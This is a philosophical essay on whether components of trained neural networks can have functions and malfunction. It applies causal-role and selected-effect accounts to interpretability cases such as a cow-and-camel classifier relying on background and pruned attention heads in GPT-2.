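# Malfunction and normativity in attributing functions to trained network components

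## Functions, norms and the parts of a trained network

A neural network is a program that runs on a very large set of numbers set by a training process rather than a programmer. People who study finished networks often describe the parts by what they are for, saying that one neuron detects curves and another responds to sand. This habit comes from biology and engineering, where something with a function, such as a kidney or a camera, can also fail to perform it. Philosophers call such a failure a malfunction, meaning roughly that a part has a function but cannot perform it, even in the conditions for which the function is defined. They have disagreed for decades about what gives a part a function, mostly with organs and tools in mind. It is not obvious that any of their answers applies to parts that nobody designed and no organism inherited.

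Suppose a network that sorts photographs into cows and camels is given a photograph of a cow on a beach and answers "camel". One engineer finds a part that usually responds to the shape of a cow, and concludes that it failed because it did not determine the answer. Another engineer finds a part that responds to sand, and concludes that it worked because it did what it had done throughout training, where nearly all the sand lay under camels. The two engineers can agree about every number in the network and still disagree about whether anything in it is broken.

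The example simplifies a real case. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) gave examples of cows that image classifiers recognised on pasture but missed or mislabelled on a beach. It then measured the problem using pictures from twenty camera traps, which stay in one place and fire automatically, so each camera's background hardly changes. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) found in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* that standard training still often leaves networks relying too heavily on the background.

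### What a function attribution claims

A heart pumps blood and makes a throbbing sound, but biologists call only the pumping its function. So "the function of the heart is to pump" must mean more than "the heart pumps".

According to Garson's *Function and Teleology*, attributing a function to something explains, roughly, why it is there. For example, the myelin around nerve fibres is there to help them conduct efficiently. The attribution also implies a norm. A kidney with inflamed filters fails to do something it is supposed to do, so a statement of its function cannot simply describe what that kidney does. Most accounts also try to distinguish functions from lucky usefulness. Noses hold up glasses, to take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), but that is not what noses are for. Not every philosopher accepts all of these aims,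 but they are the usual tests for an account of function.

A norm here is a standard that a part can meet or fall short of. Many things in nature have no such standard. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, gives the example of a planet whose regular orbit turns out to be unstable. The planet does nothing wrong, and its motion merely results from the laws of nature. Barandiaran argues that if functions did not allow for failure, the word "function" would add nothing to the description of a process.

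In most of the philosophical literature, calling functions "normative" means only that malfunction is possible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004). A man's pineal gland can have the function of secreting melatonin even though internal damage prevents it from secreting any. This standard isn't a moral one. To conclude that the gland ought to secrete melatonin, we would need a further premise, such as that the man would be better off with it. A component that helps a language model write convincing fraudulent emails could also malfunction, even though the malfunction would be a good thing.

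### Types and tokens

Discussions of malfunction move between kinds of things and particular instances of them, which philosophers call types and tokens. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* illustrates the distinction with a note to a child, "Remember: homework, homework, homework!", which contains two word types and four word tokens. The philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced the terms in 1906 with a similar example, observing that the twenty or so occurrences of "the" on a printed page are all instances of a single English word.

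"The heart is for pumping blood" is about a type. "This heart is malfunctioning" is about a token, and it judges the token by a standard that usually comes from its type. The type is easy to identify for a heart, but there are several candidates for a neuron in a trained network. The type might include the same neuron in every copy of the network, the same neuron at earlier stages of training, or every unit in any network that does a similar job. An account of function that relies on types has to specify which of these applies before we can use it to judge the cow detector.

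### Four accounts of function

The causal-role account goes back to a 1975 paper by the philosopher Robert Cummins. It defines a part's function as what the part contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* uses colour vision as an example. Researchers break the capacity to see colours down into simpler capacities, among them the different responses of three kinds of cone cell to different wavelengths of light. Then they identify the physical structures that have those simpler capacities. A part's function depends on which capacity the researchers want to explain, not on the part's history or its contribution to survival. The heart, for example, counts as a pump when they are explaining circulation, but as a noise-maker when they are explaining the capacity to produce sounds.

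The selected-effect account defines a part's function as the effect for which a selection process favoured earlier instances or states of the part, and which therefore explains why the part is there. Hearts exist today because ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them survive and reproduce. Those hearts also throbbed, but throbbing is not their function because they were not selected for it. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the best-known versions of the account, and for Neander a part malfunctions when it cannot do what it was selected for. Natural selection is the standard case, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mental content also describes versions based on learning, on conditioning, or on the brain's retention of some neural connections in preference to others. These versions are important for trained networks because networks learn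 but do not reproduce.

On the statistical account, defended mainly by Christopher Boorse, the standard is statistical normality, meaning what is typical of a reference population. Doctors count a kidney as dysfunctional if it departs from how kidneys typically work in people of the same age and sex. Barandiaran notes that this approach is widespread in the philosophy of medicine. Statistical normality does not by itself imply anything about what ought to happen.

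The design-based account is the natural one for tools and machines. Garson says a camera malfunctions when it cannot do what the manufacturer made it for, and windscreen wipers have the function of clearing water because somebody put them on the car to do that. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* includes an intended function in the definition of an artefact, so a telephone can always malfunction because of the kind of thing it is. The intention can come from users as well as the original maker, and Barandiaran traces the functions of artefacts to a social setting of design, use and repair.

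A trained network is plainly an artefact. Its parts are a stranger case, because of where they come from.

### How training makes the parts

A typical neuron in a network multiplies each number it receives from earlier neurons by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is the neuron's activation. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input. In an image classifier, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels and the final outputs are probabilities, such as 0.8 for "camel" and 0.2 for "cow".

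"Component" here means any part of a network to which someone attributes a function. It may be a single weight, a neuron, a direction (a pattern of activation spread over many neurons) or an attention head (a unit that moves information from one place in a text to another). A circuit is a group of connected components that together carry out a step of the computation.

Training starts from weights that are more or less random, so the first answers are useless. The engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how bad an answer is. A common choice for classifiers is L = −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if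 that weight went up very slightly, and shifts the weight a small step in whichever direction lowers the loss. In symbols, the weight w becomes

w − η · ∂L/∂w

where ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight and η is a small step size. The program repeats this over and over, on batch after batch of training pictures.

The loss in this procedure depends on the network's answers and the labels, and has no term for whether those answers are based on the animal. The training objective is therefore distinct from the intended task, though the two are easily confused. The training objective is the loss or reward that training actually optimises. The intended task is what the designers wanted, in this case a program that can tell a cow from a camel wherever the animal is standing. The objective may express the task well or badly.

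No one decides which neuron will do what, either. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers only need to design the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Specialised parts still appear, and Rabiza observes in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that programmers often did not foresee their roles. One of Rabiza's main examples is a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves, although the program's code contains no mention of a curve detector.

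### How researchers attribute functions today

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks do what they do. Sharkey and colleagues describe its usual procedure as a kind of reverse engineering, in which researchers divide the network into components, form a hypothesis about what each one does, and test it.

The hypothesis commonly starts from what activates the component. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, collects the ones that produce the strongest activation, and looks for what they have in common. If the top hundred pictures all contain sand, the component looks like a sand detector. This method takes little effort and is suggestive, but it can mislead badly. In one experiment that Sharkey and colleagues report, people gave very different meanings to the same directions in the language model BERT, depending on which collection of texts the examples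 came from. A strong response to sand is also only a correlation, and doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the signal.

Researchers intervene on components to find out what they do. In an ablation, they delete a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero, and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they replace the activation with one recorded from a different input. Take a language model that completes "the capital of France is" with "Paris". A researcher can copy in activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is", one component at a time, and check whether the answer moves towards "Rome". The components that move it carry whatever differs between the two prompts. This test does not detect components that carry only what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

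Interventions can also mislead, because an ablated network is in a state that training never put it in and may behave oddly for that reason alone. Sharkey and colleagues also complain that the field has too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. Claims about the curve detectors are better supported than most. The OpenAI team that studied these neurons traced the connections feeding into them, wrote down the algorithm the connections seemed to implement, and set out to build the same algorithm by hand into a fresh network.

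Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that understanding a part's role means establishing what it contributes to the behaviour of the larger system. This is very close to the causal-role account of function. Suppose an engineer silences the sand detector in the cow and camel network, and the answer for the beach photograph changes to "cow". The engineer has good evidence that the sand detector caused the mistake, but the ablation did not test whether the detector was supposed to respond to that beach.

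Williams and colleagues also point out that researchers use "feature" ambiguously, both for something inside the network and for the property of the input that it responds to. Calling the input property a "cue" and the component a "detector" is safer.

### The cows and the camels

We can work through the opening example numerically with an invented training set of 1,000 photographs, 500 of cows and 500 of camels. Each photograph contains two cues.

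The shape cue is the animal's outline, which looks like either a cow's or a camel's. It matches the label in 90% of the photographs. In the rest, the animal may be lying down or half hidden by a fence. The background cue is grass for "cow" or sand for "camel", and it matches the label in 95% of the photographs. The exceptions are camels in zoo paddocks and cows on dunes. Suppose too that the two cues' errors are independent, so that a photograph with a misleading outline is no more likely than any other to have a misleading background. The thousand photographs then divide as follows.

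| | Background agrees with label | Background disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| **Shape agrees with label** | 855 | 45 |
| **Shape disagrees** | 95 | 5 |

The network has one component that responds to shape and another that responds to background. Its answer depends on a weight for each, and gradient descent sets both weights. After training, the engineers release the classifier, and somebody uploads a photograph from outside the thousand. It shows a cow on a beach, side-on and in full view.

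## Why causal-role functions seem to leave no room for malfunction

Suppose the classifier answers "camel" for the cow on the beach. An engineer who uses the causal-role account can explain this answer thoroughly. The background component responded to the sand, and its large weight made it outweigh the shape component. Finding anything in this explanation that went wrong is much harder. Many philosophers think this difficulty is general and follows from the definition of a causal-role function.

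### Cummins's definition

Philosophers before 1975 mostly assumed that a part's function should explain why the part is there. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejected this assumption for everything except artefacts. A sundial has a pointer because somebody wanted a shadow to fall on the dial, but nobody put hearts into vertebrates for a reason. Cummins proposed that a function explains something else, namely how the larger system is able to do what it does. On this proposal, a part x of a system S has the function of doing F, relative to an analysis A of S's capacity to do G, if and only if:

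1. x is capable of doing F in S, and
2. A explains S's capacity to do G appropriately and adequately, partly by citing x's capacity to do F in S.

Because causal-role functions are relative to an analysis, the heart can count as a pump in one explanation and a noise-maker in another. The capacity being explained can also be one that nobody wants, such as the classifier's fairly reliable capacity to mislabel cows on sand. Relative to an analysis of that capacity, the background component has the function of responding to sand, and performs it very well.

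The first clause requires that x would do F in some circumstances, though x need not do it constantly. Cummins deliberately set aside what designers intend. In a footnote, he allowed that we might say a device that cannot prevent accidents has the function of preventing them, but only with reference to somebody's intention. Scientists who study brains cannot appeal to intentions in this way because they have no designer to consult.

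The second clause excludes trivial explanations. An analysis is more interesting if the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's and different in kind, and if the parts must be organised in a complicated way to produce the system's capacity. By these criteria, explaining how a network recognises cars from detectors for curves and edges does much better than explaining its electricity use by adding up the electricity used by each layer, which does badly on all three. Cummins admitted that this is a matter of degree, with no sharp line beyond which talk of functions becomes inappropriate.

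### The argument against malfunction

The trouble comes from the first clause. Together with the usual meaning of "malfunction", it gives three premises:

1. A part that has the function of doing F is capable of doing F.
2. A malfunctioning part has the function of doing F.
3. A malfunctioning part is incapable of doing F.

The first two premises imply that a malfunctioning part is capable of doing F, which contradicts the third. So if the first premise is true, nothing can malfunction. Since the other two only state what "malfunction" means, anyone who believes in malfunctions seems forced to give up the causal-role definition of function.

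The problem remains even though most failing parts still partly work. A weak heart pumps some blood, but Conley (2023), in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, notes that we can restate the function as pumping at a certain efficiency, which the weak heart cannot do.

Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) used the argument against all accounts that base functions on a thing's present structure or abilities. A defective can opener may be unable to open cans, but opening cans is still its function, which is why we call it a can opener. Similarly, pumping is still the biological purpose of a diseased heart that cannot pump. Millikan still thought Cummins's definition captured what it is to *function as* something, as clouds function as rain-makers in the water cycle. But clouds have no purpose, so a cloud that produces no rain has not failed at anything.

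Millikan distinguished being defective from being a borderline case. A monograph may be a borderline case of a book, but that does not make it a defective book. So we can't explain what makes a broken can opener defective by saying that it is a can opener only in a loose sense. Calling it defective applies a norm to it, and we need to know where that norm comes from.

### A damaged attention head

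Networks are convenient for testing these ideas because researchers can damage one part and measure what happens to the others. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) did this with GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*. They pruned the model by setting some of its weights to zero, which engineers do to reduce the computing resources a network needs, and did not retrain it afterwards.

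The test sentences had the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had traced the model's ability to complete such sentences to 26 of its 144 attention heads. These include the "name movers", which attend to the name that should come next and copy it to the output. The intact model ranked the right name above the other in 94.8% of 300 sentences.

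In one version, Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed the half of the heads with the smallest weights by their measure, including the name movers. The name movers' contribution fell to exactly zero, and accuracy fell to 45.7%, roughly what guessing would give. In another version, they kept all the heads and removed 30% of the neurons elsewhere in the network. The name movers still copied names, but they copied the wrong one. One of them gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and 5% to the right one. Accuracy fell to 17.7%, much worse than guessing. This reversal is clear from the measurements, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka's explanation of it is doubtful, because it depends on their having removed the largest neurons, and in their method section they describe removing the smallest.

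A head with all its weights at zero cannot copy anything, so by Cummins's definition it has no copying function in the pruned model and cannot be malfunctioning. The redirected head can still copy whichever name it attends to, so it keeps that function. If we analyze the pruned model's new capacity to pick the wrong person, the redirected head also has the function of promoting the wrong name.

### Accepting the conclusion

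Some philosophers, including Christopher Boorse, Paul Sheldon Davies and Cummins himself by Conley's count, accept that nothing malfunctions in the strict sense. According to Boorse, a can opener that cannot open cans may have opening them as its typical or intended function, but not as its function without qualification. Davies, who also attacks historical accounts, thinks that when we call something dysfunctional we only project our own wishes and expectations onto it.

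We lose less than one might expect by accepting this reply for the zeroed head. An engineer can still say that the head used to copy names, that pruning stopped it, and that the users would like the ability back, which is all the engineer needs to know to repair it.

The reply loses a distinction, however. Conley compares a canary's broken wing with an ostrich's wing. Neither contributes to flight, so by Cummins's definition neither has the function of enabling it, and we can no longer say that only the canary's wing is broken. Likewise, the zeroed name mover has the same status as the 118 heads that were never part of the name circuit. Boorse or Davies could restore the distinction by appealing to the unpruned model or to what the engineers wanted. But the cow and camel classifier has no earlier, better version, so there they could appeal only to what the engineers wanted.

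### Borrowing a function from sound parts

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini allows for malfunction by attributing to a faulty part the same function as the sound parts of its type, which have that function because of what they contribute. *Rethinking Biological Functions*, a blog post about this approach, describes functions as regular contributions that a type of trait makes to organisms' goals. It explains that the approach appeals to types because it is difficult to account adequately for malfunction by looking only at what an individual trait contributes.

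This works for the zeroed head if we allow some substitute for an organism's goals. In every unpruned copy of GPT-2 small, the same head has the same weights and moves names. The zeroed head therefore has the function of moving names but cannot perform it.

Attributing a function to a faulty token based on what sound tokens of the same type do works less well for faults that were there from the start. Hearts differ from one another, so a population that includes some bad hearts will normally include good ones. But copies of a network are identical, so if training left a fault in a classifier, every copy has it, and there is no sound copy on which to base the attribution.

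We could widen the type to include similar components in other networks, but then we would have to say what kind of similarity counts. Millikan objected that similarity alone never makes a thing subject to a norm. For example, a piece of driftwood that looks exactly like an oar is still not an oar.

Conley sees another problem with Piccinini's account. The function of a working part helps explain how the system around it works, but on this account the function of a faulty part doesn't help explain its system. It only describes what similar parts do in other systems.

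### More than one way to be capable

Conley thinks the argument against malfunction is invalid because "capable" can mean different things in the first and third premises. A doctor may say that a failing heart cannot pump efficiently, and also that it can, given drugs and surgery. These statements are consistent because the heart lacks the capacity to pump efficiently without treatment but has the capacity to do so with it.

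Conley divides the conditions of a capacity into triggering conditions, which would set it off, and basis conditions, which must already hold for the trigger to work. For example, a rocket with a full tank will launch if somebody presses the button, while a rocket of the same design with an empty tank will launch if somebody fills the tank and presses the button. Fuel is a basis condition of the first rocket's capacity to launch and a triggering condition of the second's. An engineer planning tomorrow's launch would say that the empty rocket is capable of launching, but a supervisor who sees an intruder running towards the button would say that it is not.

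Two capacities belong to the same equivalence class if they have the same result and the same total set of conditions, even if those conditions are divided differently into triggers and bases. Within a class, one capacity ranks below another if its triggering conditions include all of the other's and at least one more. The empty rocket's capacity ranks below the full rocket's because it has more triggering conditions.

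Conley then treats one capacity in the class as privileged. A part malfunctions if it has the function but its highest-ranking capacity in the class ranks below the privileged one. It can still have the function because a single Cummins-style analysis explains every capacity in the class. The failing heart's reduced capacity to pump still explains how well the blood circulates.

We can apply this to the name mover by taking the result to be a higher score for the right name, and "clean inputs" to be correct information from earlier parts of the network about which name occurs twice. Pruning the heads disrupted this information too.

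| Version of the model | Basis conditions that hold | Triggering conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Intact** | intact weights, clean inputs | a sentence |
| **Neurons pruned** | intact weights | a sentence, clean inputs |
| **Heads pruned** | neither | a sentence, clean inputs, intact weights |

The ranking is useful in practice because finding out what has to be supplied before a component works can show an engineer what kind of repair to try. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) compressed the language model Llama-3.1-8B by storing its weights with fewer bits, and tested how well it recalled facts. When the 4-bit version got a fact wrong, they copied activations from the full-precision model into its early layers, at the last token of the fact's subject. This significantly restored its performance, so the later layers could still do their part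 if they received clean inputs. The same treatment did not help the 2-bit version, whose accuracy had dropped to zero. Targeted repairs without retraining also helped the 4-bit model but not the 2-bit one.

Conley's definitions don't settle which components malfunction, because they are compatible with different choices of the privileged capacity. If it is the capacity in the intact model, both damaged name movers fall short of it. But an engineer might reasonably say that a name mover is only supposed to pick the right name when it receives clean inputs. The redirected head then meets the standard, and the malfunction must be earlier in the network.

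Conley takes no position on how to choose the privileged capacity, but mentions statistics, evolutionary history, designers' intentions and human attitudes among the options. Other philosophers do choose a standard. *Biological functions and dysfunctions* (2024) uses history, and counts a trait as dysfunctional if it lacks the dispositions for which it was selected. *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions* (2023) defines an item's function as a typical way in which items of its type contribute to a larger system.

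Millikan showed that the privileged capacity cannot simply be whatever a sound part can do in normal conditions. Defining "normal conditions" as those in which the part works properly would be circular. Normal conditions cannot be average conditions either. If we threw every mouse but one into outer space, the remaining mouse's main disposition in "normal conditions" would be to explode, because the average conditions for mice would be those of outer space.

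Networks add their own problem because components such as the heads in GPT-2 small all have the same shape and differ only in their weights and position. If "intact weights" can be a triggering condition, then almost any head in a late enough layer has some capacity to move names, since it would do so given the right weights. Conley concedes that the model of dysfunction is flexible enough for practically anything to count as dysfunctional, and replies that the definition of function has to supply the restrictions. That is fair, but it means a causal-role account can describe malfunctions consistently only after something else has established what the part is supposed to do.

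### Networks that almost follow an algorithm

Researchers also find errors inside undamaged networks. They say that a network carries out a certain algorithm, then treat any departure from that algorithm as a mistake.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Roughly, there must be a translation from the network's internal states to the algorithm's states that still holds when somebody intervenes. In symbols,

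τ(Run(L with change i)) = Run(H with change ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates states and ω translates changes. If a researcher alters the network, runs it and translates the result, the outcome must be the same as if the researcher had made the corresponding alteration to the algorithm and run that.

Their main example is a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs consist of identical objects or both consist of different ones, and "no" otherwise. A simple algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair are the same, then compares the two results. Suppose a network matches this algorithm except for one particular pair of different objects. That pair puts part of the network into the internal state that normally goes with "same", and the network gives the wrong answer. It is natural to say that this part of the network misrepresents the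 pair.

However, another algorithm fits the network better. It is the simple algorithm with an exception added for the awkward pair. On this description, the internal state means "same, or that one awkward pair", and it is accurate every time. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that, by their own definition, the network strictly implements the algorithm with the exception. This is much like the original argument against malfunction, that a part can never depart from an exact description of what it does.

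Many such descriptions are available. Geiger and colleagues discuss a recent theorem which implies that, under some modest assumptions and with no limit on how contrived the translation between network and algorithm may be, a large enough network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. They accept this consequence of their definition, but add that few of these algorithms would be good explanations, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs.

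They suggest two reasons for preferring the simple algorithm to the exact one. The larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, or the simple algorithm might be more useful for prediction. They conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on our being able to prefer a less accurate description to a more accurate one.

Correction is a promising source for a standard, but in most trained networks it stops when training ends. After that, the network can repeat a mistake indefinitely unless people step in. Some networks contain parts that compensate for others, such as the backup heads in GPT-2's name circuit, which take over when the name movers fail. But a backup that restores the usual output would do so even if that output were a mistake.

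Simplicity is a weaker reason to call a deviation a malfunction. An ellipse is a simpler description of a planet's path than a table of its exact positions, and often a more useful one, but the planet does not malfunction when it departs from the ellipse. Geiger and colleagues also treat some failures as evidence against the description. If a child solved the task with shapes and faces but failed with arrows, they would conclude that the child's internal state had only ever represented sameness within some limited domain. They do not say how many exceptions would justify revising the description rather than calling the part faulty.

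The example also has a built-in standard of correctness. Geiger and colleagues assume from the outset that the inputs and outputs have meanings, so the network's answer can be wrong whatever happens inside it. The classifier shows why this assumption matters. "Answer according to the animal's outline" and "answer according to the ground" are equally simple algorithms, and in the thousand training photographs the ground agrees with the label more often than the outline does. If only simplicity and fit mattered, we would have to say that the classifier was supposed to report the ground, and that it got the beach photograph right.

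## Whether a selection history makes malfunction possible

Many philosophers look to the past for the standard that malfunction requires. On the selected-effect account, a heart's function depends on what ancestral hearts did. That history doesn't change when the heart can no longer pump, so pumping can still be its function.

### Having a function and being able to perform it

As Garson explains the account, a part's history determines whether it has a function and which one, while its present dispositions determine whether it can perform that function. A part can therefore have a function it cannot perform, just as a rock can be igneous whatever has happened to it since it formed. On this account, the first premise of the argument against malfunction, that a part with the function of doing F can do F, is false.

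Neander (1991) argued in *Functions as Selected Effects* that biology needs a normative notion of function, and that such a notion has to refer to history. In the definition Buller quotes from Neander, natural selection favoured the genotype responsible for the part because of what such parts did for the organism's ancestors.

Millikan's definition also covers words, tools and customs. Roughly, an item has the function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and exists partly because they did. An item that is not a copy of anything can have a "derived" function if it was made by a device whose function is to get F done by making such items.

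Copying alone is not enough to give something a function, because each stage of any repeating cycle would then have one. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan adds that the lineage must have survived because of a correlation between a trait and its effect. A correlation requires comparison with cases that lack the trait, so the trait must, roughly, have outcompeted actual alternatives.

The definition also covers malformed items. A deaf ear still has the function of enabling hearing, and a mispronounced word keeps the function of the word the speaker was copying. Failure can even be the usual outcome. Millikan points out that a typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate, so the standard is not statistical normality.

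If functions depend on a selection history, then an exact double of you assembled by cosmic accident would have a heart with no function, which could not malfunction, because the double would have no ancestors. This is counterintuitive, but Millikan accepts it and replies that such doubles never occur. In practice, anything that looks so well organised for a purpose has the kind of history that gives it a function.

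### Davies's dilemma

Davies argues that history doesn't make malfunction possible either. According to Davies, anyone who holds the selected-effect account must say that a trait T of an organism O has the function of doing F in an environment E if and only if:

1. past instances of T in O did F in E,
2. T was heritable,
3. doing F made O better able to meet the demands of E than members of the population without T,
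4. this advantage raised O's long-term rate of reproduction relative to theirs, and
5. O, and therefore tokens of T, persisted or spread as a result.

Davies adds that the success must be recent, so that leftover traits do not keep functions they lost long ago.

The argument depends on what "T" refers to. In the nineteenth century, soot darkened the trees where peppered moths rested around Manchester, and birds then ate more of the pale moths than the dark ones. Davies calls wing colouring in general a generic trait type, which includes every variant that selection could act on. Dark colouring is the selected functional type, which includes only the variants with the property that selection favoured.

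The first four conditions describe success, so "T" in them must mean the selected functional type. For example, dark wings hid moths, and hearts able to pump kept animals alive. If "T" means the same thing in the fifth condition, the account gives functions only to tokens that have the successful property. A heart that cannot pump lacks this property, so on this account it has no function and cannot malfunction.

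If "T" instead means the generic type throughout, the account would give functions to the wrong things. The pale wings of a moth on a sooty tree would have the function of hiding it, even though selection was removing pale wings from the population. Using the narrow type in the first four conditions and the generic type in the fifth would avoid both results, but Davies objects that this equivocates by using "T" for two different types.

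In a review of Davies's book *Norms of Nature*, Brandon concludes that any norm we apply to hearts that cannot pump comes from our own interests. Such hearts may well belong to a narrow type of their own, made up of the variants that selection did not favour, and nothing in that type's history implies that its members should pump.

### Damaged hearts and malformed hearts

The philosopher Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies that the argument applies to fewer cases than Davies believes. The five conditions concern how a token came to exist, so at most they require a heart to have the successful property when it starts out. Davies assumes without argument that a heart leaves the functional type as soon as it loses this property. Without that assumption, a heart that fails after pumping for sixty years is still a heart with the function of pumping, so it malfunctions.

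This leaves congenital defects, where the part never had the ability. For these, Sullivan-Bissett proposes a type that is broader than Davies's selected functional type but narrower than the generic type. A token belongs to it, and has the function of doing F, if it meets two conditions:

- **Structure.** The token has at least one of a certain set of structural properties. Some members of the set give a part the ability to do F, and others do not.
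- **History.** The token has the right causal connection to an earlier token that had a structural property from the same set, was able to do F, and was selected for doing F.

History alone would assign the function of pumping blood to too many things. Your lungs are causally connected to your ancestors' hearts, since the same animals had both, but your lungs are not for pumping blood. The structural condition excludes lungs, along with any tissue too disordered to count as a heart. One way to define which structures meet the condition is by how closely gene expression during their development matches the process that made working hearts.

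Sullivan-Bissett's example is Holt-Oram syndrome, in which mutations in the gene TBX5 disrupt the development of the heart and upper limbs, often leaving a hole in the wall between the heart's two sides. Most of the developmental process still happens, and the result is clearly a heart, so it is malfunctioning even if it never worked properly.

Given this reply, Davies's charge of equivocation fails. A recipe may spread because cakes made from it usually rise. If one comes out flat, it is still a cake made from that recipe, and it still exists because earlier cakes rose. Saying so does not confuse successful cakes with cakes in general. Similarly, the genes for hearts spread because working hearts succeeded, and those genes sometimes produce a heart that does not work. Following Neander, Maarten Franssen makes the related point that selection depends on a trait's average contribution, so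 some past tokens of the trait may have contributed nothing.

Davies is right that ancestry alone cannot determine which present things belong to a functional type. We also need a test of membership that does not require the ability to perform the function, and Sullivan-Bissett's test is vague. The phrase "reasonable attempt" at making a heart is a metaphor, as Sullivan-Bissett acknowledges, because natural selection does not attempt anything. The vagueness matters little for hearts, because biologists can study their development and most cases are clear.

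Davies also asks what "supposed to" could mean if the only facts are that ancestors did something and left more descendants. Millikan answers that "supposed to" is as undemanding here as "ought" is when we look at the evening sky and say that tomorrow ought to be sunny. Malfunction needs only a standard of this kind, and the effect that explains why parts of that type exist is a less arbitrary standard than most.

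### What counts as a component's lineage

To apply the account to an attention head, we have to decide which earlier things count as its ancestors, the way earlier hearts are ancestors of a present-day heart. We can grant for now, as a separate matter, that gradient descent is a form of selection.

A prior difficulty is deciding what counts as one part. In *Real Traits, Real Functions?*, Allen (2002) notes that discussions of function usually take the notion of a trait for granted, although it is hard to define. An engineering-style analysis can draw a trait's boundaries wherever suits the researcher, but philosophers have usually thought that accounts based on selection need objective boundaries. The network's program fixes the boundaries of weights, neurons and heads, but a circuit's boundary depends partly on how large an effect a researcher requires before including a head, which makes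 the circuit's ancestors harder to identify.

#### Earlier states of the same head

Because training changes the weights in small steps, a head inherits nearly everything from its state one step before. If its earlier states moved names, and training preserved this ability because it lowered the loss, those states look like successful ancestors. Engineers can save the weights at intervals and test what the head did at each point. Biologists rarely have such good evidence, and according to Brandon, Davies also objects that stories about past selection are hard to support.

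However, a single training run contains only one version of the head at a time, so the head has no actual competitors of the kind Millikan requires. Garson relaxes the copying requirement. Neurons do not reproduce, but some last longer than others because of what they do, and Garson thinks this is enough to give them functions. Garson also requires the items to belong to a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, to avoid giving functions to hard pebbles that outlast soft ones on a beach.

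Ordinary training does not delete heads, so a name mover has not outlasted any other head. It is more like another of Garson's examples, an infant who learns that a piercing cry brings its father sooner than a softer one, and so keeps crying that way. On this comparison, training retains the head's disposition to move names over other dispositions the head could have had.

If earlier states count as ancestors, whether a component is malfunctioning also depends on how far back we look. Suppose engineers continue training a language model on only computer code, and a name mover head gradually takes on a different job. It can no longer move names, although its distant ancestors could. Calling it broken would be like saying that adults malfunction because they have lost the infant's instinct to suckle. Davies's requirement of recent success implies that the head's function has changed, which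 is the better answer.

#### Copies of the weights

Copies of a finished network fit Millikan's definition more easily. If people keep copying a model because it completes text well, and abandon rivals that do worse, then its name mover heads exist partly because of what earlier name mover heads did. Hearts are selected in the same indirect way, by helping whole animals survive. Each head is also easy to match with its ancestor, since copying preserves its position.

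Copying a file copies everything in it, including attention heads that contribute nothing. Being copied therefore does not by itself give a component a function, just as inheriting a heart that throbs does not give the throbbing a function.

#### Matching parts in other networks

Engineers can train the same design twice from different random weights, and each run may produce a name mover head. Neither head is a copy of the other, and similarity alone does not make them a lineage.

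Still, both heads come from the same training program, and engineers reuse a training program if the networks it produced before worked well. In Neander's definition, a genotype connects today's heart to ancestral hearts, and the training program could connect networks in a similar way.

Derived functions offer another way to use this common source. Garson reports Conley's proposal that a brain connection, which does not reproduce, can derive a function from the mechanism that produced it. Roloff notes in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Garson concedes derived functions might work for such new traits.

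Derived proper functions work less well for components of networks, as Millikan's example of a chameleon shows. The mechanism that rearranges the chameleon's pigments has the general function of matching its skin to the background, so when the chameleon sits on something brown, the mechanism's function is to make the skin brown. A training program has the general function of lowering the loss on whatever data it receives. Only brown skin matches a brown background, but many different arrangements of weights may lower the loss about equally well. The program would have performed its function whichever head ended up moving names, so no particular head derives the function of moving names from it.

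### A memory error and a failed training run

Suppose a company copies GPT-2 small onto a server, and one of its name mover heads works normally until a memory error flips a single bit in one of the weights that the head uses to write its output. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. This value swamps the rest of the head's output, and the head can no longer copy names.

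This head malfunctions if either its own earlier states or earlier copies of the model count as its ancestors. It worked as a name mover when it arrived on the server, so Sullivan-Bissett's reply about later damage is enough to cover it. The same reasoning applies to the name movers that pruning reduced to zero, but not to the 118 heads that were never part of the name circuit. The selected-effect account can therefore distinguish a canary's broken wing from an ostrich's wing, which the causal-role account could not do by itself.

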